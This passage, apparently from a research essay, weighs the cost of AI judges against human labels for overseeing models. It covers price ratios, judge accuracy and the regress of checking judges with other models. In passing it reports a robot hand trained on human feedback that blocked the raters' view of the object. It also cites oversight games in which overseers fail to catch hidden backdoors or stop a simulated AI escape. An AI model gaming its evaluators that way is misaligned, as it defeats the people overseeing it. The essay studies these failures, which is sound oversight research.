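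The human price of $1.30 is an estimate based on a different dataset, in which about 39,000 to 45,000 crowdworker samples cost at least $60,000. On these figures, human data costs 127 times as much as synthetic data for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarisation.

Judging accounts for nearly all of the cost of synthetic data. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67, because the judge compared each pair 32 times and the majority decided the label. With one vote per pair, each example would have cost about $0.0005, and human data would have cost about 2,800 times as much.

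A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Models trained on synthetic data made most of their improvement within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off or got worse. At the same budgets, the best human helpfulness data barely improved the models. With 10,000 human examples, priced at $13,000, two of the three models beat their best synthetic-data result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation. The researchers tested no budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data for helpfulness may have caught up well before $13,000.

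The researchers varied the price per human example from $1.00 to $1.60 and their conclusions did not change, but other studies' prices are well outside that range. The 10,000 human examples would cost $6,700 at Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 each, and $100,000 at $10 each. A model also did the scoring in this study. On 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other.

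| Comparison | Human price | AI price | Human price ÷ AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, one pair of summaries | $0.67 | $0.057 | 12 |
| Li and colleagues, one prompt, stated total | ¥150 | ¥0.32 | 470 |
| Li and colleagues, one prompt, 36 pairs at ¥6.3 | ¥226.8 | ¥0.32 | 710 |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one piece of preference data | $1 or more | under $0.01 | over 100 |
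| Hakimi and colleagues, one comment, stated average | $0.083 | $0.001 | 77 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, one comment, single rating | $0.043 | $0.001 | 40 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, whole training set as stated | $316 | $28 | 11 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, one helpfulness example | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, one summarisation example | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |

### What moves the ratio

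The price of a human label depends first on how much there is to read and who reads it. A crowdworker needs about ten seconds to label a TikTok comment, typically 13 words long, and much longer for a Reddit post with two summaries. None of the calculations above uses an expert's price. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people with experience in AI safety, a fifty-minute code review costs $125. An AI judge that cost a hundred times as much as Lee and colleagues' would still be about 22 times cheaper than that review. But the reviewer may also find faults that the judge misses, in which case the two prices are not for the same thing. The cost objection is mainly about reviews of this kind, so applying the published ratios to it requires extrapolation.

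Labeling each pair more than once can raise the price of both human and AI labels. Li and colleagues used three annotators per pair, which tripled their price for human labels. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 AI votes per pair, making their helpfulness examples about 22 times as expensive as they would have been with one vote.

Judges that reason at length cost more because they write more, and providers usually charge more for tokens written than for tokens read. Lee and colleagues' judge wrote 61 tokens per judgement, while the one Banerjee and colleagues used for summaries wrote about 680. Hakimi and colleagues ran a second judge, Qwen3.5, on all the comments both with and without reasoning. At hardware rental prices, this cost about $73 with reasoning and $7 without. The classifiers trained on the labels made with reasoning were not consistently better.

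An AI judge that uses tools, such as code execution or document search, adds the cost of running them and of processing their output. This cost has no natural limit. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of reasoning puzzles. The model was solving the puzzles, not judging answers to them, but a judge that used as much compute per task would cost more than most human experts.

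The wording of the judge's instructions affects the quality of the labels the money buys. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a single verdict on each comment, it agreed with the reference labels 77.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 84.4% when they split the task into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays them negatively.

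Hakimi and colleagues left the work of finding the better wording out of both prices per label, because the judge and the crowdworkers used the same guidelines. They had first developed the two questions for people, after a trial in which ten crowdworkers answering the single question barely agreed with one another. One day of design work at $150 an hour would add $0.046 to each of the 25,974 AI labels. That is over forty times what the judge itself cost per label, and about the price of a crowdworker's label. Human raters need instructions too, so including design work reduces the ratio of human to AI prices more than it reduces the saving in dollars.

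A developer who uses a judge also needs some human labels to test how good it is. In the TikTok study, these test labels cost about $251, whether AI or humans supplied the training labels. Including them, the AI route costs $279 and the human route $416, only one and a half times as much. But the cost of the test labels is fixed. For a million training comments with one label each, the totals would be about $1,330 for AI and $43,600 for humans, or about 33 times as much, provided the same 1,200 test comments were still enough.

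List prices also leave out the cost of failed runs and of the engineers who set up the judge. Prices depend, too, on how soon the developer needs the answer. Hakimi and colleagues used OpenAI's batch service, which charges half the standard rate and returns results within 24 hours. At the standard rate, their $28 bill would have been $56. The discount works for labelling a training set but not when an agent is waiting for permission to act.

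### Cost per correct label

A cheap label is no bargain if it is often wrong. A simple correction is to divide the price of a label by the share of labels that are correct:

cost per correct label = price per label ÷ share correct

Li and colleagues provide the numbers for an example. They found that ChatGPT tended to favour detailed, well-styled answers to problems even when the answers were wrong. They therefore developed a staged method for maths and multiple-choice questions:

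1. The judge checks the final result in each answer against a standard answer.
2. Every correct answer beats every wrong one. Pairs of wrong answers receive no preference, and training ignores them.
3. The judge compares pairs of correct answers by the quality of their reasoning.

Human evaluators then checked a sample of 500 pairs from each main type of prompt. The table shows how often the judge's preference was right, excluding ties. The researchers kept the basic method for the last two types, which the staged method was not designed to handle.

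| Type of prompt | Basic judging | Staged judging |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.13% | 82.21% |
| Maths | 55.55% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.05% | 78.05% |
| Other | 56.60% | 56.60% |

Staged judging raised the average cost per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Dividing by 36 pairs gives the price per label, and dividing again by the share correct gives the cost per correct label for maths:

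- basic: ¥0.32 ÷ 36 ÷ 0.5555 ≈ ¥0.016
- staged: ¥0.35 ÷ 36 ÷ 0.80 ≈ ¥0.012

The staged method raises the cost per label by 9% but lowers the cost per correct label by 24%. The two prices are averages over all types of prompt, and the staged method adds work only for maths and multiple choice, so the increase for a maths prompt was probably more than ¥0.03. If basic judging of a maths prompt costs ¥0.32, the staged method is still cheaper per correct label as long as it adds less than ¥0.14.

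Li and colleagues' cost analysis does not mention the expense of writing standard answers, which could change the result. They note that most open datasets include these answers and that people can write them for private ones. Suppose a person writes one for ¥2.1, the price of one annotator's judgement of a pair. The staged method then costs ¥2.45 per prompt and about ¥0.085 per correct label, five times as much as basic judging. This is still far less than the ¥2.1 for a single human label, because one standard answer helps to label up to 36 pairs.

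A more serious weakness of cost per correct label is that it ignores the harm done by wrong labels. If five of the nine answers to a maths prompt are wrong, ten of the 36 pairs contain two wrong answers, and the staged method gives those pairs no label. It labels the other 26 pairs, about 21 correctly and five wrongly, while basic judging labels all 36, 20 correctly and 16 wrongly. Both methods cost about the same per correct label, but a developer would much prefer to train on the staged labels.

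Cost per correct label includes labels that a judge could get right by guessing, and a coin toss would be right about half of the time at no cost. The basic judge did no better than that on multiple-choice questions, yet its cost per correct label there was only ¥0.018. It makes more sense to divide the price by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%. For maths, this gives ¥0.16 for basic judging and ¥0.032 for the staged method, a fivefold difference, compared with 24% for cost per correct label.

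Label quality may also have decided whether training helped. The share of answers that human evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points after training on basic labels and rose by 2.08 points with the full new method. On the 240 test prompts, that is eleven fewer satisfactory answers and five more, so chance may account for part of the difference. The new method also included extra training examples about harmful requests.

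The same logic applies to whether a more expensive judge is worth its price. In the TikTok study, reasoning raised Qwen3.5's agreement with the reference labels from 78.9% to 80.3%. If that difference held for all 25,974 comments, the extra $66 that reasoning cost bought about 364 more correct labels, at $0.18 each. A crowdworker's label cost $0.043, so the developer would have done better to spend the $66 on people. The 1.4-point difference is also small enough that it might be due to chance, in which case the extra spending bought no improvement.

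Human labels need the correction too. An expert relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments, and on average 84.6% of the crowdworkers had given the same label as the expert. GPT-5.2 agreed with the crowd's majority label 84.4% of the time. The two percentages are based on different reference labels, but they give no reason to think the human labels were much more accurate, so the price ratio for that task would change little.

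### Whether judging is getting cheaper

The case for cheap judges assumes that judging of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Prices per token have fallen since 2023. At the July 2026 rates that Banerjee and colleagues used for Qwen-3-32B, the tokens in Lee and colleagues' calculation would cost about $0.00055, roughly a hundredth of the original $0.057. This comparison doesn't account for any difference in accuracy between the two judges or for the newer one's longer answers. Two of Qwen's actual judgements of summaries cost about $0.0012, so the saving per label is closer to fiftyfold.

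The price per token can therefore fall much faster than the price of a finished judgement. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying token prices by the number of tokens models used to complete whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year. The estimates are uncertain, especially for software engineering, where the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to an annual rise of about 47%. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the cost fell about 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring.

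Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline with a different method. He built an index from over 21,000 posted prices and adjusted it for the models' capability, as economists do with computer prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year. It fell in steps as better models entered the market at prices similar to those of older models. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

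Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate follows the models that offered the best performance for their price, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The two also cover different periods.

Zhu's data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen, or that it has stopped falling. His token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months. He notes that his data cannot test a rival estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

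Which price trend matters to a developer depends on whether it switches judges. A developer that keeps a judge it has already checked can expect little saving, since the posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. It may even pay more, because Gundlach and colleagues saw some prices rise when cheap providers dropped old models. A developer that moves to the cheapest model that is good enough can benefit from the faster declines, but it has to check each new judge.

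Using the strongest available judge has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks grew threefold to eighteenfold a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. If the cost of judging followed the same trend for three years, a label that costs $0.01 today would cost $0.27 to $58.

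## The case that the cost moves to trusting the judges

A label is worth buying only if there is some reason to believe it. If a developer wants to know which of two summaries people prefer, a human rater's choice is some evidence because it is a small sample of those preferences. An AI judge predicts what people would prefer, so somebody has to find out how accurate its predictions are. On this view, cheap labels move the cost of oversight to establishing that the judge is reliable.

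Checking the judge can lead to a regress. If a second model checks it, somebody has to check the second model, and a third would raise the same problem. If people do the checking, the developer is paying for human labels again. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) write in *Who Validates the Validators?* that a model used as an evaluator inherits the problems of the models it evaluates, and that fully aligning one with its user would require the user to label every output, which would defeat the evaluator's purpose. So a developer who saves money with a judge always relies on some labels that nobody has checked.

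### The charge of circularity

David Krueger, an AI researcher, co-wrote the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues that proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains each generation of models with help from the last. He later raised the regress as his main objection to this kind of research. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he calls it a chicken-and-egg problem. The case for trusting a new system is that a safe assistant helped to oversee it, but the case for trusting that assistant is that an earlier safe assistant helped to oversee it. Krueger compares this to a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first number, and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. He thinks that nobody has yet built a safe assistant to serve as the first case, so the later steps are unsupported.

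Krueger expects that even all the human labour available would be too little for robust alignment, and that developers will need methods that learn more from each label. He would also limit AI systems to simpler tasks that people feel able to judge without AI help. Where developers use AI-assisted judgements, he suggests collecting unaided human ones as well and releasing a system only if it is judged safe both ways. That precaution would make oversight cost more than human judgement alone. One commenter replied that the danger comes from models capable of complex work, whether or not anyone trains them to do it, and that people facing such models may need help from aligned AI systems.

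*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Krueger also co-wrote, reaches a similar conclusion. Casper and colleagues accept that AI feedback is cheaper, but argue that it still depends on people, who produced the data the judge learned from and who control its instructions. Besides Lee and colleagues' results, they cite experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10% and 46% of the time. They are unsure whether AI feedback can safely add to human feedback, but are firmer that it cannot be a complete solution, even in theory, because of the "bootstrapping problem" of making sure the model giving the feedback is itself aligned.

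*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further and argues that when one language model judges another, the justification is circular by construction, so neither a better model nor better calibration can fix this. The claim is too strong for a judge whose labels people have compared with reference labels, because that evidence comes from outside any language model. It fits better when only other models have checked the judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models judging one another can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgement, for example because they all favour fluent answers over accurate ones. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that assess other judges' verdicts, finds limited value in extra layers, because models share biases and the added layer mostly checks whether a verdict is consistent.

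The shortage of human labels pushes developers towards such arrangements anyway. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems that rewrite prompts automatically and use judges to score the results. For one benchmark, senior engineers rated the quality of 15 directories of code. Wahi then tuned a model until its ratings came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to rate another 39, so almost three-quarters of the reference labels came from a model. Wahi admits that the paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was no benchmark at all.

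### A standard that changes during grading

Checking a judge against human labels assumes that people have a settled standard for the judge to meet. Shankar and colleagues found that people often don't have one. Their tool, EvalGen, uses a model to propose criteria for good outputs and several ways to test each one, some as code and others as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that best match those marks. Nine people who used language models in their work tried it on a prompt for extracting named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

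Participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, a problem Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they had not thought of, and some changed what an existing criterion meant. Two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant marked outputs bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Participants' ratings of how well the finished tests matched their own grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. A judge that matched someone's first ten grades could be wrong by the twentieth because the person's criteria had changed.

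A study of nine people doing one small task cannot show how much criteria would drift in a large project with written guidelines. Drift is also a problem for human labels, since a crowdworker's early labels may follow a standard that the developer later abandons. But drift makes people harder to remove from the process, because they discover what they want by looking at outputs, and a developer who looks only at a judge's scores won't.

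In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and fitted a model evaluator to the first. They used control ideas to separate real improvement from a change in the raters' standards. If people rate an unchanged idea differently the second time, their standards have changed, and the evaluator was fitted to the old ones. Checking for this adds human work because people have to rate the same ideas again.

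One advantage of *Constitutional AI* was that a developer could rewrite a sentence of the standard and run the judge again, but this works only if the judge follows the revision. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested something similar on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria. The researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and left the conversation and the answer unchanged. The verdict should always have flipped, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers looked over them by hand, some may not have been true opposites. Even so, a developer who rewrites the instructions needs new evidence that the labels have changed as intended.

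### Human raters also err

Defenders of cheap judges can answer that human labels need checking too. Casper and colleagues themselves give many reasons, including that raters paid per example have an incentive to cut corners, some hand their work to chatbots, and several raters can make the same mistake. In a study they cite, by Saunders and colleagues, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls it precarious to treat human judgement as a gold standard, and proposes testing judges without human labels.

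This answer rebuts comparisons that count the cost of checking for AI judges but not for human labels. Checking is still necessary, though. If human labels are unreliable on a task, they are also a poor reference for testing a judge on it, and the developer knows less about both. Tests without human labels can expose a judge that contradicts itself, but a judge can be consistent and wrong. Casper and colleagues add that models can fail together in ways that people do not, for instance when an attacker finds wording that fools the models.

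### How long one check lasts

The cost of checking also depends on how many labels one check covers. In the TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, the human test labels cost nine times as much as the judge's work. If the judge worked on a million comments, the same human labels would cost about a quarter as much as its work.

The saving remains large even if experts have to provide the reference labels. At $125 for a fifty-minute code review, 1,200 reference reviews would cost $150,000. Spread over a million code changes assessed by a judge, that is 15 cents per change, compared with $125 for human review. If the developer had to repeat the whole check ten times, the cost would rise to $1.50 per change, about an eightieth of the human price. The 1,200 figure comes from the TikTok study, and a different task might need many more.

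These calculations assume that the check stays valid for every label it covers, but it may not if the judge, the material or the standard changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether a shift in scores comes from the system or from its judge. Its experiments imitate two ordinary causes of a shift in the judge, a new version of the underlying model and stricter scoring instructions. A developer who sees only the scores might not notice either change. Each move to a cheaper judge also needs a new check. The material changes whenever the developer trains a new model, and criteria drift changes the standard.

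### Whether judging is easier than doing

If evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, as Leike argued, the regress may not be a serious problem. Each checker could be less capable than the system it checks, and people could do the last check. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, hypothesising that criticising a critique can be easier than writing the critique. A person who could not find the flaw in a long proof might still be able to tell whether someone else's objection to the proof is sound.

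The difficulty of judging depends on what the judge can see. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that saw only a model's output with judges that also saw the source material behind it. On one dataset, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5. The worst judge with the source reached 0.775, so access to the source mattered more than the choice of model. People have the same limitation. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of reaching for it. To assess an AI agent, a judge may need the whole record of the agent's work, which makes each label more expensive.

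Some work can't be checked quickly even when all the information is available. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that human approval of such research does not indicate that it is correct. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith, a researcher now at Anthropic, writes that people can evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. He hopes that AI systems doing experimental research, which is easier to assess, could do much of the work of testing and improving ways to evaluate conceptual research.

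Where a mechanical test exists, it can end the regress of judges checking judges without a person. In Wahi's systems, a model graded each proposed change to a prompt, and a program then applied the approved changes and ran the tests again. Over about fifty rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including six that the grading model had approved but that made the results worse. One of those six cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The tests also used nearly all the computing power in the one run for which Wahi gives full figures, about 45 million tokens compared with about 15,000 for the models that diagnosed faults, wrote changes and graded them. But developers want judges mainly for work that no program can score, and in some of Wahi's tests a judge decided whether the output passed.

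### Passing trust up a chain

Another possibility is to pass trust from one model to the next. John Wentworth argues against relying on this in *Godzilla Strategies*, where he compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He considers such plans brittle, because a single unforeseen problem can ruin them. One commenter replied that a sensible plan would start with an ordinary policeman, whom people understand. That policeman would help create a slightly more powerful one who still does what the first wants, and so on. If the next one would be a monster, the last trustworthy policeman could warn people and stop.

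*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a chain like this would work. Every step has to succeed, so if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time. Dividing the same gap in ability into more steps makes each step easier but gives the chain more chances to fail.

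Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at each step by having models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent trying to defeat it, then fitting chess-style ratings to the results. They used these estimates to calculate how well the best chain would do if the final system were 400 points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven.

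| Game | Overseer's task | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The result for debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. The chances of success fall further as the final system gets stronger. Adding steps can help a lot if the overseer has the advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and in some calculations it raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. If the opponent has the advantage, a single step appears to be best.

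These estimates are rough. The models, all from early 2025 or before, were playing roles the researchers assigned, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. It also starts from a trustworthy overseer, which is the first case Krueger says is missing. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, or of any agreement on what would be enough.

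People may still be able to supply the first case. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that overseeing a system less capable than people should not be very hard, because a person can read what it did and say whether anything was wrong. These labels could establish a first assistant, though people would have to be paid to provide them. The chain would save money if later steps needed few new human labels, but the author doubts that people can reliably check systems more capable than themselves.

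Several commenters on Wentworth's post also objected that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Data centres, for example, keep several copies of a file so they can recover it if one goes bad. Wentworth answered that a well-developed theory explains why error correction works for stored data, and that no comparable theory exists for AI. Another commenter noted that safety engineering relies on failures being mostly independent. Three judges that each miss 20% of harmful actions will all miss the same action only 0.8% of the time if their failures are independent, but 20% of the time if they have the same blind spots.

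### What evidence could settle

Oversight can still be cheap when the regress ends with a person or a mechanical test. The disagreement is about how much it costs to get there, and depends largely on four questions that experiments can answer.

1. How accurate are judges on work that is hard to check? If they match careful experts there, they can replace the most expensive human labels. If they do well only where ordinary raters also do well, the costliest part of oversight remains.
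2. Do judges make the same errors as one another and as the models they assess? If their errors are mostly independent, models can do much of the checking. If not, additional judges add little, and the work returns to people.
3. Does a judge stay accurate while a model is training on its labels? If so, one check may cover a whole training run. If training leads the model towards the judge's mistakes, the developer has to keep paying for new checks.
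4. How many human labels does it take to check a judge? A small, fixed number would shrink the human share of the bill without ending it. If the number has to grow with the volume of work or the ability of the systems, much of the original cost will come back.

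## How accurate judges are on work that is hard to check

The best-known evidence in favour of model judges is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between chatbot answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. By this measure, GPT-4 was as good a rater as another expert.

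The comparisons came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight areas, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a version in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on which answer was better. The researchers considered the voters experts because most were graduate students and more skilled than typical crowdworkers.

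The 85% figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Choosing at random among the three verdicts would give 33%. Excluding ties again, GPT-4's agreement with the experts rose from about 70% when the two models were of similar strength to nearly 100% when they were far apart. In RLHF and RLAIF, the two answers usually come from the same model, so the 70% figure is probably the better guide.

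The study also gives early evidence that AI judges can fail on harder work. On ten maths questions, each tried with the two answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one case it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, though it often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. Having it solve the problems without seeing the answers, then grade using its own solutions as a guide, reduced the failures to 3.

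A model's high agreement with people on one task is a poor predictor of its agreement on another. *LLMs Instead of Human Judges?* compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets and found that each model's correlation with people varied widely across datasets. The cost objection is about work that is expensive to check because it takes a careful person an hour or requires a specialist's training.

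### Judging compared with answering

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on pairs of answers where the right verdict does not depend on human opinion. The researchers took college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems, all with checkable answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so style offers few clues to which is correct. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

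GPT-4o chose correctly in 51% of pairs when asked only for a verdict, and in 57% when told to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues call the lower score no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time. Still, both scores are far below 85%.

The highest score in the paper, added in a 2025 revision, is 81%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, reached it at its highest reasoning setting and scored 71% at its lowest. Newer models would probably do better, because models have since improved greatly at maths and programming.

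Tan and colleagues also had several of the judges answer the questions themselves. Leike's case for AI-assisted oversight relies on evaluation being easier than production, which this experiment tests directly. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model and task | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering | 49 | 53 | 59 | 74 | 55 |
| GPT-4o, judging | 51 | 54 | 75 | 60 | 57 |
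| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering | 61 | 62 | 61 | 88 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging | 62 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 64 |
| o3-mini (high), judging | 68 | 90 | 88 | 100 | 81 |

Overall, these models were about as good at judging as at answering, but all four that did both tasks judged maths better than they solved it and judged code worse than they wrote it. A mistake in a written solution is visible on the page, whereas a program can look correct and still fail on an unusual input. There were only 42 coding pairs, so Claude's 24-point gap is a difference of ten pairs.

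o3-mini's perfect coding score suggests that the weakness in coding was temporary. Moving o3-mini from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised accuracy from 69% to 90% on reasoning puzzles, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge questions. A judge that reasons for longer can find a faulty step, but it presumably cannot produce a fact it never learned.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

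For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), finance professionals wrote 160 questions. They also marked 1,200 model answers to these questions and to others from existing datasets as correct or incorrect. One question was to compare three accounting methods for reporting one company's stake in another. An AI judge's ability to grade answers to a question was closely linked to its ability to answer that question correctly itself.

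*No Free Labels* warns that a good average can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can answer 80% of the questions, and agrees with experts on 95% of the labels for those questions but only 60% for the rest. Its overall agreement is 88%. Yet two-thirds of its errors are on the questions it cannot answer, where a developer most needs help, and the developer cannot tell which questions those are without expert answers.

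Krumdick and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference answer written by a person largely solves the problem, because the judge then only has to compare two texts. In Zheng and colleagues' maths experiment, GPT-4 used its own solutions as references, but a judge can write its own reference only for questions it can answer. Li and colleagues' staged method for maths also relied on standard answers.

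Reference answers can also introduce errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a judge on answers to Korean legal questions, giving it the official answers as references. The judge agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time, and the evaluators agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). When the official answer was brief, the judge tended to mark down more specific answers. It also accepted generic answers that the human evaluators penalised for leaving out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

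### What the judge has to see

Some faults are hard to find only because the judge lacks the material that would expose them. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot.

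In this study, giving judges the source changed their balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while switching judges changed it by about 0.02 at most, even though the most expensive of the three judges costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. The choice of model made a large difference on JudgeBench, because judges there already had all the material they needed to find the error and lacked only the skill or knowledge to use it.

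The experiments also show when a reference answer can replace the source. The next table compares sentences from news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable, with answers to factual questions that have one correct answer.

| What the judge saw | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
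| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For factual questions, the reference helped the judge more than the source did, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries, the reference didn't help by itself, and adding it to the source removed most of the source's benefit. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it also had a reference summary. A correct sentence may report something that the reference summary omits, and the judge then treats it as unsupported. The brief official answers in *Beyond Case Law* caused the same problem.

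Giving the judge the source need not be expensive. In one experiment, the researchers gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. This approach could greatly reduce the cost of reading long material, such as a 50,000-token record of an agent's work.

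But that saving may not carry over to agents. On long-document summarisation, the source raised the judge's score only from 0.689 to 0.700. Choosing the sentences nearest to an agent's claims would also miss a harmful action that the agent never mentioned. Researchers at the company Hosho ran the study and recorded 83 numerical predictions in advance. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them.

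### Where experts disagree

Much expensive work can't be checked against an answer key or a definitive source. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) studies business decisions of this kind. Researchers at the company Sovrano AI had 47 professionals write 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. One question is whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Each question came with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer would include.

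Six leading models answered the questions. Two professionals graded each answer against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning and practicality, and ranked it against the others. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, so grading all six for one question took around five hours, or fifty minutes per answer.

Even with this much time, the graders often disagreed. One gave a model's memo about the grocery chain an average score of 4.2 out of 5, and the other gave it 1.8. They were much closer on the checklist, where they gave the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Breaking quality into specific requirements seems to remove some of the disagreement, as it did with the TikTok comments.

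The researchers then had another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, do the same grading. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two graders rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Basis of the ranking | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Scores for quality | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
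| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. By direct preference, two experts therefore agreed on about 67% of pairs, and the judge agreed with an expert on about 74%. The 2023 result on MT-Bench was similar, but the work here takes far longer to assess.

Arnal and colleagues do not accept that the judge was a better grader than a second expert. They think the correlation was inflated because the judge gave strong models higher scores than the experts did and weak models lower ones. But exaggerating the differences would not change τ, which depends only on the order of the scores. A more likely explanation is that the judge was more consistent than a person. Experts differ in taste and make occasional mistakes, which reduces the agreement between any two of them. A judge could agree with an expert more closely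 than a second expert does by recognising the style of generally stronger models and ranking them first every time, without noticing the faults in a particular answer.

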